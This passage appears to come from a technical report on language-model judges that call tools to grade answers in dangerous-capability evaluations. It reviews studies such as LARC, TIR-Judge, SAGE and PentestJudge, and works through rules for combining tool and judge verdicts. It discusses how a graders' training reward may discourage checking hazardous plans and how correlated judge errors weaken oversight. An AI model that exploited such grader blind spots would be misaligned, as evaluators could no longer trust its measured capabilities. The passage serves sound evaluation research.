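Human reviewers examined 132 of the decisions and judged 122 of them (92 per cent) correct. They were checking whether each decision matched the evidence the agent had retrieved, so a decision could count as correct even if the agent had consulted the wrong database. Wang and colleagues report that GeneAgent sometimes endorsed a wrong name after consulting an unsuitable database, and that it rejected some right names because its databases didn't cover them. The 92 per cent figure therefore reflects how well GPT-4 read the entries it found, not how often the agent consulted a suitable database.

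Despite the 92 per cent figure, the final answers improved only slightly on average. On the largest test set, GeneAgent's names had an average similarity of 0.705 to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.689 with the same prompt and no checks. The benefit was clearer in the number of perfect matches. GeneAgent produced 15 among 1,106 gene sets, and GPT-4 produced three.

#### A chemistry judge with and without tools

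*LARC* (Baker, Adu-Ampratwum and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a ChemCrow-style judge. The system plans syntheses that avoid a given hazard, such as carcinogens. A planning program proposes reactions, and a model judge rates each one from 1 (completely violates the constraint) to 5 (satisfies it). The judge writes its evaluation instructions once, at the start of a task. It then rates the reactions from its own knowledge or with three tools: a learned predictor of carcinogens, a comparison with substances known to ignite in air, and a program that recognises a specified molecule.

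The planner uses the ratings to decide which routes to pursue:

$$V'(m,R) = V(m,R) + \lambda \sum_{r \in R} S(r)$$

Here $V(m,R)$ is the planner's own estimate of how promising it is to extend route $R$ from molecule $m$, $S(r)$ is the judge's rating of reaction $r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the ratings count.

Baker and colleagues ran 48 tasks with Mistral Nemo, a small open model, as the judge, first with the tools and then without:

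| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 43 | 41 |
| Valid routes that also avoided the hazard | 35 | 22 |
| Success rate over 48 tasks | 72.9% | 45.8% |

The tools made almost no difference to whether a route was valid, which was mainly the planner's job. The judge's job was to avoid the hazard, and with the tools, the share of valid routes that did so rose from 54 to 81 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that tools can improve a chemistry judge, at least a small one.

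The LARC study is weaker evidence for letting the judge choose its own tools. The tasks involved three kinds of constraint and the judge had one tool for each, so a simple rule could have picked the right tool every time. Baker and colleagues didn't compare LARC with such a rule. They also measured the success of the routes, not the accuracy of the individual ratings.

Using a larger model as the judge didn't help. On the 28 tasks about carcinogens, LARC succeeded in 82.1 per cent with Mistral Nemo as the judge and 64.3 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference of five tasks that could be partly chance. When LARC produced a route that broke the constraint, the cause was often an error in a tool's output or in how the judge interpreted it. For example, the benchmark defined carcinogens by an official classification, while the judge's tool only predicted whether a molecule was carcinogenic.

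A grader also must not copy LARC's default score. While the planner is exploring, LARC gives a 5 to any reaction that the judge hasn't rated yet, so that the search doesn't abandon new routes too early. This does little harm in LARC because the judge rates those reactions before the planner chooses a route to extend. A grader without that second stage would pass every unchecked step.

### From GPT-4 to the agents of 2026

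ChemCrow's designers assumed that a language model knew too little chemistry to work alone, but that assumption is now less safe. *Synthelite* (2025) has a language model propose the steps of a synthesis from its own chemical knowledge, and reports success rates of up to 95 per cent at meeting users' constraints. Baker and colleagues describe 2025 work by Bran, ChemCrow's first author, in which a text-only model ranks complete routes by how well they fit a constraint, though they object that the model's own knowledge may not be enough for some constraints. Still, EvaluatorGPT's failure in 2023 is poor evidence of how a text-only judge would do in 2026.

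The number of available tools has grown too. *CheMatAgent* (2025) assembled 137 tools for chemistry and materials science, including eight from ChemCrow. But models differ greatly in whether they use them. *MolDesignBench* (2026), a test of molecular design, gave models 17 tools. The commercial general-purpose models used a wide range of them, while a version of ether0, the chemistry model discussed earlier, averaged zero tool calls. Chemical training alone evidently doesn't make a model suitable as a ChemCrow-style verifier.

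Recent synthesis agents let the model control strategy but give it much less control over the chemistry. In *RetroAgent* (2026), the model chooses which part of the search to pursue and which tools to consult, but every reaction must come from a validated set of templates. *ReTRACE* (2026) likewise places a language model inside a deterministic framework of chemistry software. It draws on earlier results suggesting that language models are most useful for assessing strategy, reasoning about constraints and coordinating tools, while specialised models are still needed to propose individual reactions.

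A verifier could use this division of labour, except that it should treat a reaction outside its templates as unresolved rather than reject it. A planning agent loses little by rejecting such a reaction, because it can look for another.

The graders of these agents have gained less freedom to choose their own tools than the agents have. *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery* (van Weesep, 2025) repeated ChemCrow's arrangement, with tool-using agents answering 26 questions and GPT-4o judging the answers. The judge summarised each answer and graded the summary, so that answers wouldn't score higher merely for being longer. This addresses part of EvaluatorGPT's bias, but the judge still has to recognise when a summarised synthesis is wrong.

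Other recent benchmarks use fixed programs. In *MolDesignBench*, software determines whether a molecule passes. Five chemistry researchers rated 80 of the molecules for how well they satisfied the task, and those that had passed scored higher than those that had failed. *Crucible* avoids model judges on the grounds that their scores can shift. Its design task lets a model submit "null" to indicate that no molecule can meet the constraints, and the program can reward that answer when it is correct.

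Both benchmarks can work this way because they ask for outputs a program can check, such as a structure or a data file, rather than a written plan.

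## How well judges choose and read their own tools

A judge that selects its own tools has to get four things right. It must notice that an answer needs a check, choose a check that can settle the point, give the tool correct input, and read the result correctly. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed, as the paracetamol plan that promises 20 grams illustrates:

| Step | How it fails | With the paracetamol plan |
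|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The judge finds the answer convincing and checks nothing | It accepts the 20 grams |
| Choosing | The judge runs a check that can't settle the point | It searches the web for the route instead of calculating the yield |
| Input | The right tool gets the wrong data | It types 109 grams instead of 10.9 |
| Reading | The judge misunderstands or dismisses a correct result | It treats 15.1 grams as close enough to 20 |

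Suppose each step succeeds with some probability once the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the judge benefits from a check it needs is then

$$P = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{choose}} \times p_{\text{input}} \times p_{\text{read}}$$

A judge that gets each of the four steps right nine times out of ten benefits from only $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent, of the checks it needs. In a fixed pipeline, the designers have already done the first two steps. If they included the right check and the other two steps are equally reliable, the figure is $0.9^2$, or 81 per cent.

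These rates are made up, and real ones are hard to find. Most researchers report only whether the final verdict was right, so readers have to infer which step failed from how the verdicts change when the researchers alter the setup. Most of the experiments also concern mathematics, code or factual answers. Only PentestJudge, described below, has judges grade logs of simulated computer intrusions, which are close to a dangerous-capability test.

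### Three tools to choose from

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that picks the better of two answers to the same question. A language model first reads each answer and responds to set questions about it, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. Its responses determine which of three tools run:

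- A fact-checker splits the answer into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and looks for support with up to three web searches per claim.
- A code checker runs the answer's code and can write new tests for it.
- A mathematics checker uses the same code interpreter, with instructions to verify the calculations.

A model then reads the tools' conclusions alongside both answers and makes the choice. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary text-only judge. The best of these on average was ArenaHard, a long prompt that asks GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing the two. The percentages below show how often each version picked the answer known to be better:

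| Test | Pairs | ArenaHard alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 310 | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | 100 | 78% | 80% |
| School mathematics that GPT-4o had got wrong | 116 | Better than every version with tools | About 56% |
| RewardMATH, another mathematics test | 483 | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| Simple programming problems | 164 per language | Above 97% | Up to 9 points lower |

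ArenaHard's accuracy on hard programming problems rose by 34 points, but it started about 12 points below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. It therefore ended about 22 points above guessing, which is still a substantial improvement. GPT-4 had written all the wrong answers, and the text-only judges tended to prefer them, possibly because these judges favour the style of related models. Running the code removed this preference.

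On long factual answers, the prompt mattered nearly as much as the tools. With a minimal prompt and no tools, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 63 per cent of pairs. Adding tools raised this to 81 per cent, while switching to the ArenaHard prompt without tools raised it to 78 per cent. If a judge is poorly prompted, an evaluator could easily credit the tools with an improvement that a better prompt would also have produced.

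The two mathematics tests seem to conflict, possibly because the first contains only problems that GPT-4o had failed, and each pair includes its wrong answer. If GPT-4o misunderstood a problem when solving it, it may well write a checking program based on the same misunderstanding, which would then run without errors and confirm the wrong answer. The tools helped on RewardMATH, which didn't select its problems this way. A chemistry judge could fail similarly if it misread which ingredient limits the yield, because the calculator would return an accurate figure for the wrong ingredient.

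Judges graded simple programming problems almost perfectly without running the code, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that running it added noise to their verdicts.

#### How much the choosing contributed

The gains in this study are weak evidence about how well the model chose its tools. On the hard programming problems, the first mathematics test and the factual answers, the system fell back on the text-only judge in only 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2 per cent of cases respectively. A rule that ran a code check on every programming answer would have behaved almost identically. The improvement from 38 to 72 per cent is therefore evidence that giving a judge test results helps, and a fixed pipeline could also supply those results.

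Choosing mattered more on a mixture of chat and safety questions, for which Findeis and colleagues had not designed the tools. The system fell back on the text-only judge for 73.9 per cent of these questions. Agreement fell by less than two points overall, but all of that loss must come from the 26.1 per cent of cases in which a tool ran, where agreement could have fallen by as much as seven or eight points.

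Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the wrong verdicts from this mixture. The judge had chosen an unsuitable tool in nine of them. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. Six cases belong to both groups, and the other nine had more varied causes. Because all 30 involved a tool, the sample can't show how often the judge failed to call a tool it needed.

At least six of the nine unsuitable choices were on safety questions. The judge should have preferred the answer that refused a dangerous request, but it ran the fact-checker and preferred the more accurate answer. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the fact-checker would often be the right tool, because the grader wants to know whether the hazardous content is accurate. The nine failures therefore don't give an error rate for such evaluations, but they show that a judge must know a grade's purpose to choose the right tool.

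### Tools without guidance

The judge in this study had little freedom, since it could call each tool only once per answer and had set questions to help it decide. Findeis and colleagues had tried looser versions and found them much less reliable. They also tested GPT-4o with a code interpreter and web search but without the set questions, the specialised instructions for each tool or the separate final step. Access to the tools did not notably improve its results on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o also often ignored the required output format, so many of its verdicts were unusable.

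Guidance therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least for a model from 2024. Findeis and colleagues removed all of it at once, so their comparison can't show which part mattered. Without guidance, GPT-4o may have skipped the tools, used them badly or misread the results.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train the missing skill into the judge. Their TIR-Judge writes Python code while it grades, sees the output, and can then write more code or rule. They trained it on about 26,000 items from mathematics, programming, general conversation, safety and other areas. The table gives average accuracy on a benchmark that covers general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. The judge either scored answers one at a time or compared them in pairs:

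| Judge | One at a time, no code | One at a time, with code | Pairs, no code | Pairs, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 61.1 | 56.7 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| TIR-Judge, Qwen3-8B after training | – | 70.3 | – | 75.7 |

Giving the small model a code tool without training did not help it compare pairs of answers, and made it worse at scoring answers one at a time. After training, the same model improved by about ten points on pairs. Some of that gain could have come from practice at judging, so Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with code was better at reasoning and at checking whether answers had followed instructions, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

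Xu and colleagues conclude that training is essential for a judge to use tools well. This seems to depend on the model, since Gemini gained three to five points in their own tests without such training. But on a separate test of judging code, Gemini's accuracy fell from 53.3 to 47.9 per cent when it scored answers one at a time with the tool. A judge without a test suite has to write its own tests, and if it gets an expected result wrong, it may reject a correct program. The drop on simple programming problems in the study by Findeis and colleagues might have the same cause.

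When the small model Qwen3-8B scored answers one at a time, the code tool reduced its accuracy from 57.4 to 34.0 per cent on answers that had to meet exact conditions, such as writing entirely in capital letters. Code should help most with such answers. Faulty code is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since syntax and format errors together came to about 6 per cent. Accuracy more likely fell so far below 50 per cent because the judge often gave both answers the same score, which counts as an error. After training, accuracy on these answers was 77.8 per cent.

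In one example, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code, counted 58 and 60 Os in the two answers, and found that only the first was entirely in capitals. Qwen3-8B, untrained and without code, counted 23 and 20, then wrote that the answer with 20 had more. Code would have fixed the counting, but a judge that misreads its own numbers could also misread a tool's.

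#### Rewards that discourage checking

The training reward also affects when the judge decides to check:

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9\,I)$$

$R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $I$ is 1 if the code ran without errors, the judge made at most three calls, and the output had the right format. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 if all three conditions are met and 0.1 if any is not, for example because one piece of code crashed.

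For safety and general helpfulness questions, Xu and colleagues also required the judge not to use any tool. A correct verdict that relied on a tool earned only 0.1. This suits their purpose, because code rarely helps to decide whether a chatbot should have refused. But a plan for making a dangerous compound looks like a safety question, and a judge trained this way may have learned not to check such answers with tools. It could therefore skip the yield calculation in the cases that matter for a dangerous-capability evaluation. The paper reports no tests of TIR-Judge on such plans, so this is an unconfirmed risk to look for.

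When several attempts at an item reached the right verdict, Xu and colleagues kept only one for the next round of training, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. This makes the judge faster, but it may also teach the judge to skip a second check that would have confirmed the first.

### Writing the query and reading the evidence

Search-based judges make it easier to separate input errors from reading errors, because some of them always search. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) introduced a judge for short factual answers. The judge writes a search query from the question, summarises the top three results, notes whether they support the answer, and uses the notes to write a better query. After a set number of rounds, it rules the answer true or false.

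By this report's definition, TALE is a fixed pipeline in which a model writes the queries. Its published algorithm always starts with a search and runs the same number of rounds, although You et al. class it among the judges that search only when their evidence looks weak. Because TALE always searches, its mistakes come from the queries, the search results or how the model reads them.

Without search, the judges accepted far too many answers. GPT-3.5 rated 85.7 per cent of its own answers to a set of multi-step questions as correct. With TALE's search it accepted 50.3 per cent, close to the 47.4 per cent given by a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. On a set of ambiguous questions, search reduced the share it accepted from 81.0 to 64.0 per cent, and the word-overlap measure gave 63.4 per cent.

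The successor is by the same researchers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SAGE*, added a series of tests that took the procedure apart. The table gives the kappa between the judge and the majority of three human graders, with GPT-4o-mini both answering and judging:

| Setup | Ambiguous questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, results straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
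| One search, with a summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The first search brought the largest single gain on both sets. On ambiguous questions, further rounds also helped a good deal. But performance dipped slightly at two rounds because some revised queries were off-topic, and it declined at four because the extra sources were redundant or irrelevant.

Badshah and colleagues also compared queries written by the judge with simply searching for the original question. Judge-written queries raised the score on ambiguous questions from 0.84 to 0.96. This score averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers, and 1 is perfect. On multi-step questions it rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. So a model can be better than a fixed rule at supplying a tool's input. The opposite was true in the work on reaction diagrams described earlier, where models introduced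 errors when they retyped structures. This is probably because a search query has to be composed, whereas the correct structure or mass already exists and only has to be copied.

To find out where SAGE still failed, the researchers examined 100 cases in which it disagreed with the human majority:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was accurate, but the judge misread it or reasoned badly from it | 32 |
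| The judge misunderstood the question and wrote poor queries | 23 |
| The searches found too little | 15 |
| The evidence was inconclusive, and the judge invented support from memory | 13 |
| The sources conflicted, and the judge weighed them badly | 7 |

The categories account for 90 of the 100 cases. In 52, the problem arose when the judge interpreted its search results. Poor queries caused 23. A separate review of the queries in the same 100 cases supports this, since 72 per cent were on-topic and sufficient and only 7 per cent were clearly off-topic. ChemCrow's invented double bond was also a reading error. The SAGE judges were small or old models, and stronger ones would presumably read better, but a pipeline that passes its results to a model judge is still open to this kind of mistake.

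The quality of the tool also matters. Replacing only the search engine lowered the final kappa on ambiguous questions from 0.91 to 0.85 with one alternative and to 0.70 with another. SAGE also has no way to discount several sources that repeat the same error.

The 15 cases with too little evidence are especially worrying for grading dangerous-capability answers. SAGE must rule true or false even when its searches find nothing useful, and a test of rare expert knowledge often asks about things that are hard to find online. A judge that treated missing evidence as a sign of error would underrate the models that know the most. This is another reason to allow an "unresolved" verdict.

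#### Supplying the evidence in advance

Evaluators can also collect documents before the judge begins. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for the training data of CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models. If a question came from a particular document, such as a report on an attack, the pipeline can attach that document. Otherwise, one model proposes two search queries from the question alone. A second model, which is also given the original answer and the required format, keeps only the queries that should add useful information. The pipeline then keeps at most two readable results per query, up to four in all.

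Unlike SAGE, the pipeline doesn't summarise what it finds. Levi and colleagues observed that automatic summaries often leave out critical details. In chemistry, a summary of a published procedure could easily drop the word "dry" beside a weight, and the judge would have no sign that the distinction existed. Full documents also have a drawback, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input, which is one reason for the limit of four.

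The questions in a dangerous-capability test are usually fixed in advance, so experts could choose a few documents for each question and give them to the judge every time. The judge would then only have to read them. If the tested model took an approach the experts didn't foresee, the documents wouldn't cover it, and the judge would still need a search tool.

### Finding the right part of a log

An action log already contains the evidence, but the judge may not find it. In *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on GPT-4.1 attacked a practice network of five Windows machines and tried to gain administrator control over part of it. Attempts averaged 138 tool calls. Because such logs can be too long for some judge models to read at once, the judge receives tools for searching the log and opening parts of it.

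Security experts broke the assessment down into yes-or-no requirements. These covered results, such as reaching a certain machine, as well as stealth and persistence, such as trying several methods before giving up. The judge ruled on each requirement separately, and Caldwell and colleagues compared its rulings with an expert's. They report that similarly skilled experts didn't disagree when they graded the same log. These experts agreed far more than the professionals in *PRBench* did, which suggests that the requirements were unusually clear.

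The best judge model reached an F1 score of 0.83, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the requirements that both judge and expert marked as met, $FP$ those that only the judge marked as met, and $FN$ those that only the expert did. The score is hard to interpret alone because it leaves out requirements that both marked as unmet. If the agent had met 71 per cent of the requirements, a judge that passed every one without opening the log would also score 0.83. Caldwell and colleagues include a judge that guesses at random for comparison, but this one would be harder to beat.

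Models that were better at using tools agreed more closely with the experts. This may be because finding the evidence was the bottleneck, but models that use tools well also tend to be better in other ways, including at reading, which could explain the closer agreement.

With tools of this kind, it is much harder to confirm that the agent never touched a certain machine than to confirm that it reached one. A single passage in the log can show that the agent reached a machine, but to rule out contact the judge has to be sure that no such passage exists. A search for the machine's name could miss a command that used its network address, so a judge that stops after one empty search could wrongly mark the requirement as met. A fixed program that listed every machine contacted in the log would be more reliable here. Models with similar overall scores also struggled with different types of requirement,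 so an evaluator might use different judges for different parts of a rubric.

Caldwell and colleagues also found that weaker, cheaper models could judge attacks by stronger ones. This is compatible with the conclusion from ChemCrow that a model without the knowledge to answer a question can't grade the answers, because a log records what happened when the agent tried something. A judge can see that a password worked without knowing how to find it. A written synthesis plan contains no such record, so its judge has to know more or run more checks. All the PentestJudge logs came from one agent attempting one task, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to other intrusions.

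### Five agent judges against three text-only ones

You and colleagues brought several of these systems together in their survey. They compared five agent judges with three text-only judges that had received training in reasoning. Each had to identify the better answer on three benchmarks, and the table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
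|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agent | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agent | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agent | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agent | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Text-only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Text-only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Text-only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

Only TIR-Judge clearly beats the text-only judges on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench it appears to fall slightly behind two of them, but the survey's score for it may be too low. Xu and colleagues report 72.0 on JudgeBench for the version of TIR-Judge whose other two scores match the survey's, and that score would put it first.

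The other agents look even worse when compared with their base model. You and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to run both VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification, which divides the assessment among several judges. According to Xu and colleagues, plain Qwen3-8B scores 87.0, 77.9 and 67.5 on these benchmarks when it compares pairs. Both agents scored lower on all three, VerifiAgent by 17 to 22 points. The prompts and settings differed, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would be surprising if these agents had improved the model at all.

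Themis performed close to chance throughout. Findeis and colleagues found the same on other data, where it agreed with the right answer 48.0 to 49.5 per cent of the time, though they couldn't rule out a mistake in their own setup. They also note that its code tool needs a set of tests for each item, which ordinary benchmarks don't provide, so on some of the data Themis called the tool and got nothing useful back.

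You and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks are a limited test of judges that gather evidence. Many items ask which of two chat answers people prefer, and a calculator can't settle that. Tool errors also matter less when a judge compares two answers than when it grades dangerous capabilities. A tool that wrongly faults both answers may not change which one the judge prefers, but the same error would lower the grade of an answer judged alone.

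### What tool use costs

SAGE has the most detailed cost figures. On 50 ambiguous questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Badshah and colleagues measured:

| Setup | Model calls per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 1.65 |
| One search | 1 | 3.15 |
| Three rounds | 10 | 26.32 |

The full procedure took 26 seconds, 16 times as long as a judge without search. Searching took only about three of those seconds, and the rest went on the model's ten calls, which have to run one after another. But the three searches made up most of the cost, $0.003 of about $0.0043 per answer at April 2026 prices.

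At that rate, grading 1,000 answers costs $4.30. Ruling separately on each of 20 rubric items per answer, the way PentestJudge rules on each requirement, would raise the total to $86. A leading model would cost much more than GPT-4o-mini, and chemistry software could be slower than a web search. Even so, the cost seems modest compared with the time of the experts who would otherwise grade the answers. Speed matters more when a judge has to give feedback during training.

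Findeis and colleagues give no prices but note that the tool-using steps took most of their computing power. Xu and colleagues found that TIR-Judge needed no more time per verdict than comparable judges without tools, partly because its training favored short attempts. Most of the resources it needs go into training, which requires thousands of graded examples and several powerful processors.

A tool-calling judge could in principle use less compute than a fixed pipeline, because it can skip checks that an answer doesn't need. SAGE doesn't test this, since it runs three rounds even when the first search provides enough evidence. Its creators plan to let it stop early, which would save time on easy questions, but the judge would also have to determine when it has enough evidence.

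### Testing who should choose

None of these studies keeps the judge model and the tools the same and varies only who chooses the checks. The comparison between the guided judge of Findeis and colleagues and GPT-4o with free access to similar tools comes closest, but the instructions, the output format and the fact-checking procedure also changed. A better experiment would use one judge model, one set of tools and one set of answers under four conditions:

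| Condition | Who chooses the checks | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nobody | How well the judge does alone |
| Fixed | The designers, in advance | What the evidence adds |
| Free | The judge, while grading | What the judge's choices add or lose |
| Replayed | Nobody; a fresh copy of the judge gets the results from the free condition | Whether the judge reads results better when it has asked for them itself |

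The answers could be harmless synthesis plans like the one for paracetamol. Some would contain a single planted fault that one of the tools can reveal. Others would be sound but look suspicious, for example because they use an unusual route, so that the experiment also measures whether judges under-rate good plans. Since the researchers know which check each plan needs, they could use the logs to record whether the judge noticed that the check was needed, chose the right tool, entered the right data and understood the result. The free judge may choose differently each time, so it should grade every plan more than once.

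The experiment would need more answers than many of the studies in this report had. Suppose the free judge is right and the pipeline wrong on 10 per cent of plans, and the reverse is true on 5 per cent. The researchers would need about 470 plans to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, according to a standard calculation for paired results. With only 100 plans, they would probably miss it.

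They would also have to finish the pipeline before seeing the plans, which someone else should write. Otherwise they could include a check for every planted fault, and the free judge would have no chance to notice something they had overlooked.

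## How tool verdicts and judge verdicts are combined

A judge can run the right check, read the result correctly and still disagree with it. In the paracetamol example, the yield check fails the plan on the rubric item about consistent quantities, because 20 grams is more than the possible 15.1. The judge may still want to pass the item, perhaps because it takes the 20 for a slip in an otherwise good plan. The grader needs a combination rule to turn the two verdicts into one grade. These are the main options:

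| Rule | How it sets the grade | Result if the check fails the item and the judge would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The tool verdict settles the grade | Fail |
| Both must agree | A pass requires a pass from each | Fail |
| Either suffices | One pass is enough | Pass |
| Weighted score | A formula adds the two verdicts with fixed weights | Half marks, if the weights are equal |
| Evidence only | The judge sees the tool verdict and rules freely | Pass, unless the 15.1 changes the judge's mind |
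| Override with stated reasons | The tool verdict stands unless the judge gives a reason of an agreed kind | Fail, unless the judge can point to a word such as "damp" |
| Referral | A human decides whenever the two disagree | Whatever the chemist decides |

Some of these rules overlap, because a gate may work in only one direction. If a failed check settles the grade but a passed check leaves it to the judge, an answer must pass both, which is the same as "both must agree". If a passed check settles the grade but a failed check leaves it to the judge, an answer needs to pass only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a mathematics grader of the second kind, in which a model judge reviews only the answers that a rule-based check has rejected. This grader accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the check alone did, and over 98 per cent of the answers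 it accepted were correct.

A weighted score also reduces to another rule if both verdicts are a plain yes or no. Suppose the check counts for 0.6 and the judge for 0.4. With a pass mark of 0.3, a yes from either is enough; with 0.5, the check alone decides; and with 0.8, both must say yes. Weights matter more when the judge gives a graded score, but a high score for fluency can then make up for a failed check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) limits this effect in training for mathematics by anchoring a model's graded score to the result of a rule-based check.

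Most of the tool-calling judges in the previous section treat tool results only as evidence, with no fixed weight, so a judge may follow the tool verdict on one answer and dismiss it on the next.

### A thousand answers

Suppose a developer grades 1,000 answers, of which 100 are capable. In this made-up example, the check catches 95 per cent of the capable answers and clears 80 per cent of the rest, while the judge catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the judge is no more likely to miss a capable answer when the check has missed it.

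The judge alone finds 80 capable answers and raises 90 false alarms, which are 10 per cent of the other 900. If both must agree, the rates multiply:

$$100 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 = 76 \qquad 900 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 18$$

If either suffices, the grader misses a capable answer only when both miss it, and clears another answer only when both clear it:

$$100 \times (1 - 0.05 \times 0.20) = 99 \qquad 900 \times (1 - 0.80 \times 0.90) = 252$$

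| Rule | Capable answers found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Check alone (a full gate) | 95 | 5 | 180 |
| Both must agree | 76 | 24 | 18 |
| Either suffices | 99 | 1 | 252 |

None of the rules is best in every respect, and combining the two verdicts here mostly trades one kind of error for the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic grading, compares graders using the Youden index, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The index is 0.70 for the judge, 0.75 for the check, 0.74 if both must agree and 0.71 if either suffices.

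The choice therefore depends on how much worse a missed capable answer is than a false alarm. Let $w$ be the number of false alarms the developer would accept to avoid one missed capable answer. If each miss counts as $w$ false alarms, the error total is $24w + 18$ for "both must agree", $5w + 180$ for the check alone, and $w + 252$ for "either suffices". Requiring both gives the lowest total if $w$ is below about 8.5, the check alone does between 8.5 and 18, and "either suffices" does above 18. The judge alone never gives the lowest total. A developer who considers under-rating a much worse mistake than over-rating should accept many false alarms.

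Referring disagreements to a human expert avoids most of this trade-off but takes the expert's time. The check and the judge disagree on 257 of the 1,000 answers, and 23 of those 257 are capable. If the expert decided all 257 correctly, the grader would find 99 capable answers with only 18 false alarms.

### When the judge skips the check

A fixed pipeline runs the check on all 1,000 answers. Suppose instead that the judge calls it on a random 70 per cent, and that either verdict suffices. The checked answers do as well as before, and the judge grades the others alone:

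$$0.7 \times 99 + 0.3 \times 80 = 93.3 \qquad 0.7 \times 252 + 0.3 \times 90 = 203.4$$

The grader finds about 93 capable answers and raises 203 false alarms, so skipping checks at random loses about six capable answers and avoids 49 false alarms.

A judge doesn't skip checks at random, though. It skips them when it feels sure of its verdict, and it may be sure for bad reasons. Suppose it never calls the check on 30 of the capable answers, and these are hard ones of which it catches only half. It catches 15 of those 30, so it must catch 65 of the other 70 to reach its total of 80. The check then recovers 95 per cent of the remaining five:

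$$15 + 65 + 0.95 \times 5 = 84.75$$

If the judge skips the check on hard answers, the grader finds only about 85 capable answers, although the judge still checks 70 per cent of them. Running the check every time adds 19 capable answers to the 80 the judge finds on its own. A judge that skips checks at random still adds about 13 of those 19, but one that skips the hard answers adds fewer than five. How often a judge used its tools is therefore a poor measure of how much they helped.

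### When both make the same mistake

The arithmetic has assumed independent errors, but a hard answer may well fool both the check and the judge. Let $\phi$ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independence. The share of capable answers that both miss is then

$$0.05 \times 0.20 + \phi\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}$$

A similar formula gives the shared false alarms. The next table compares independent errors, errors with a correlation of 0.3, and errors that overlap completely. With complete overlap, the check misses only answers that the judge also misses, and the judge raises false alarms only where the check also does.

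| | Independent | Correlation 0.3 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree: found / false alarms | 76 / 18 | 79 / 50 | 80 / 90 |
| Either suffices: found / false alarms | 99 / 252 | 96 / 220 | 95 / 180 |
| Disagreements to refer | 257 | 187 | 105 |

With complete overlap, combining the verdicts gains nothing. "Both must agree" gives the same grades as the judge alone, and "either suffices" gives the same grades as the check alone. Correlation is especially misleading under referral. A correlation of 0.3 leaves the human 70 fewer cases to review, which makes the grader look more reliable, but the grader misses nearly four capable answers instead of one and raises 50 false alarms instead of 18.

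Language models often do make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, pick the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The researchers convert such a figure into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

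Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. For these ten judges, the result is about 3.5.

Stronger judges were more accurate but more likely to be wrong on the same cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since the correlation was 0.42 for strong judges from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap in errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, whoever made them.

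Different kinds of judges may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge. Running one kind after the other therefore improved the grades only slightly.

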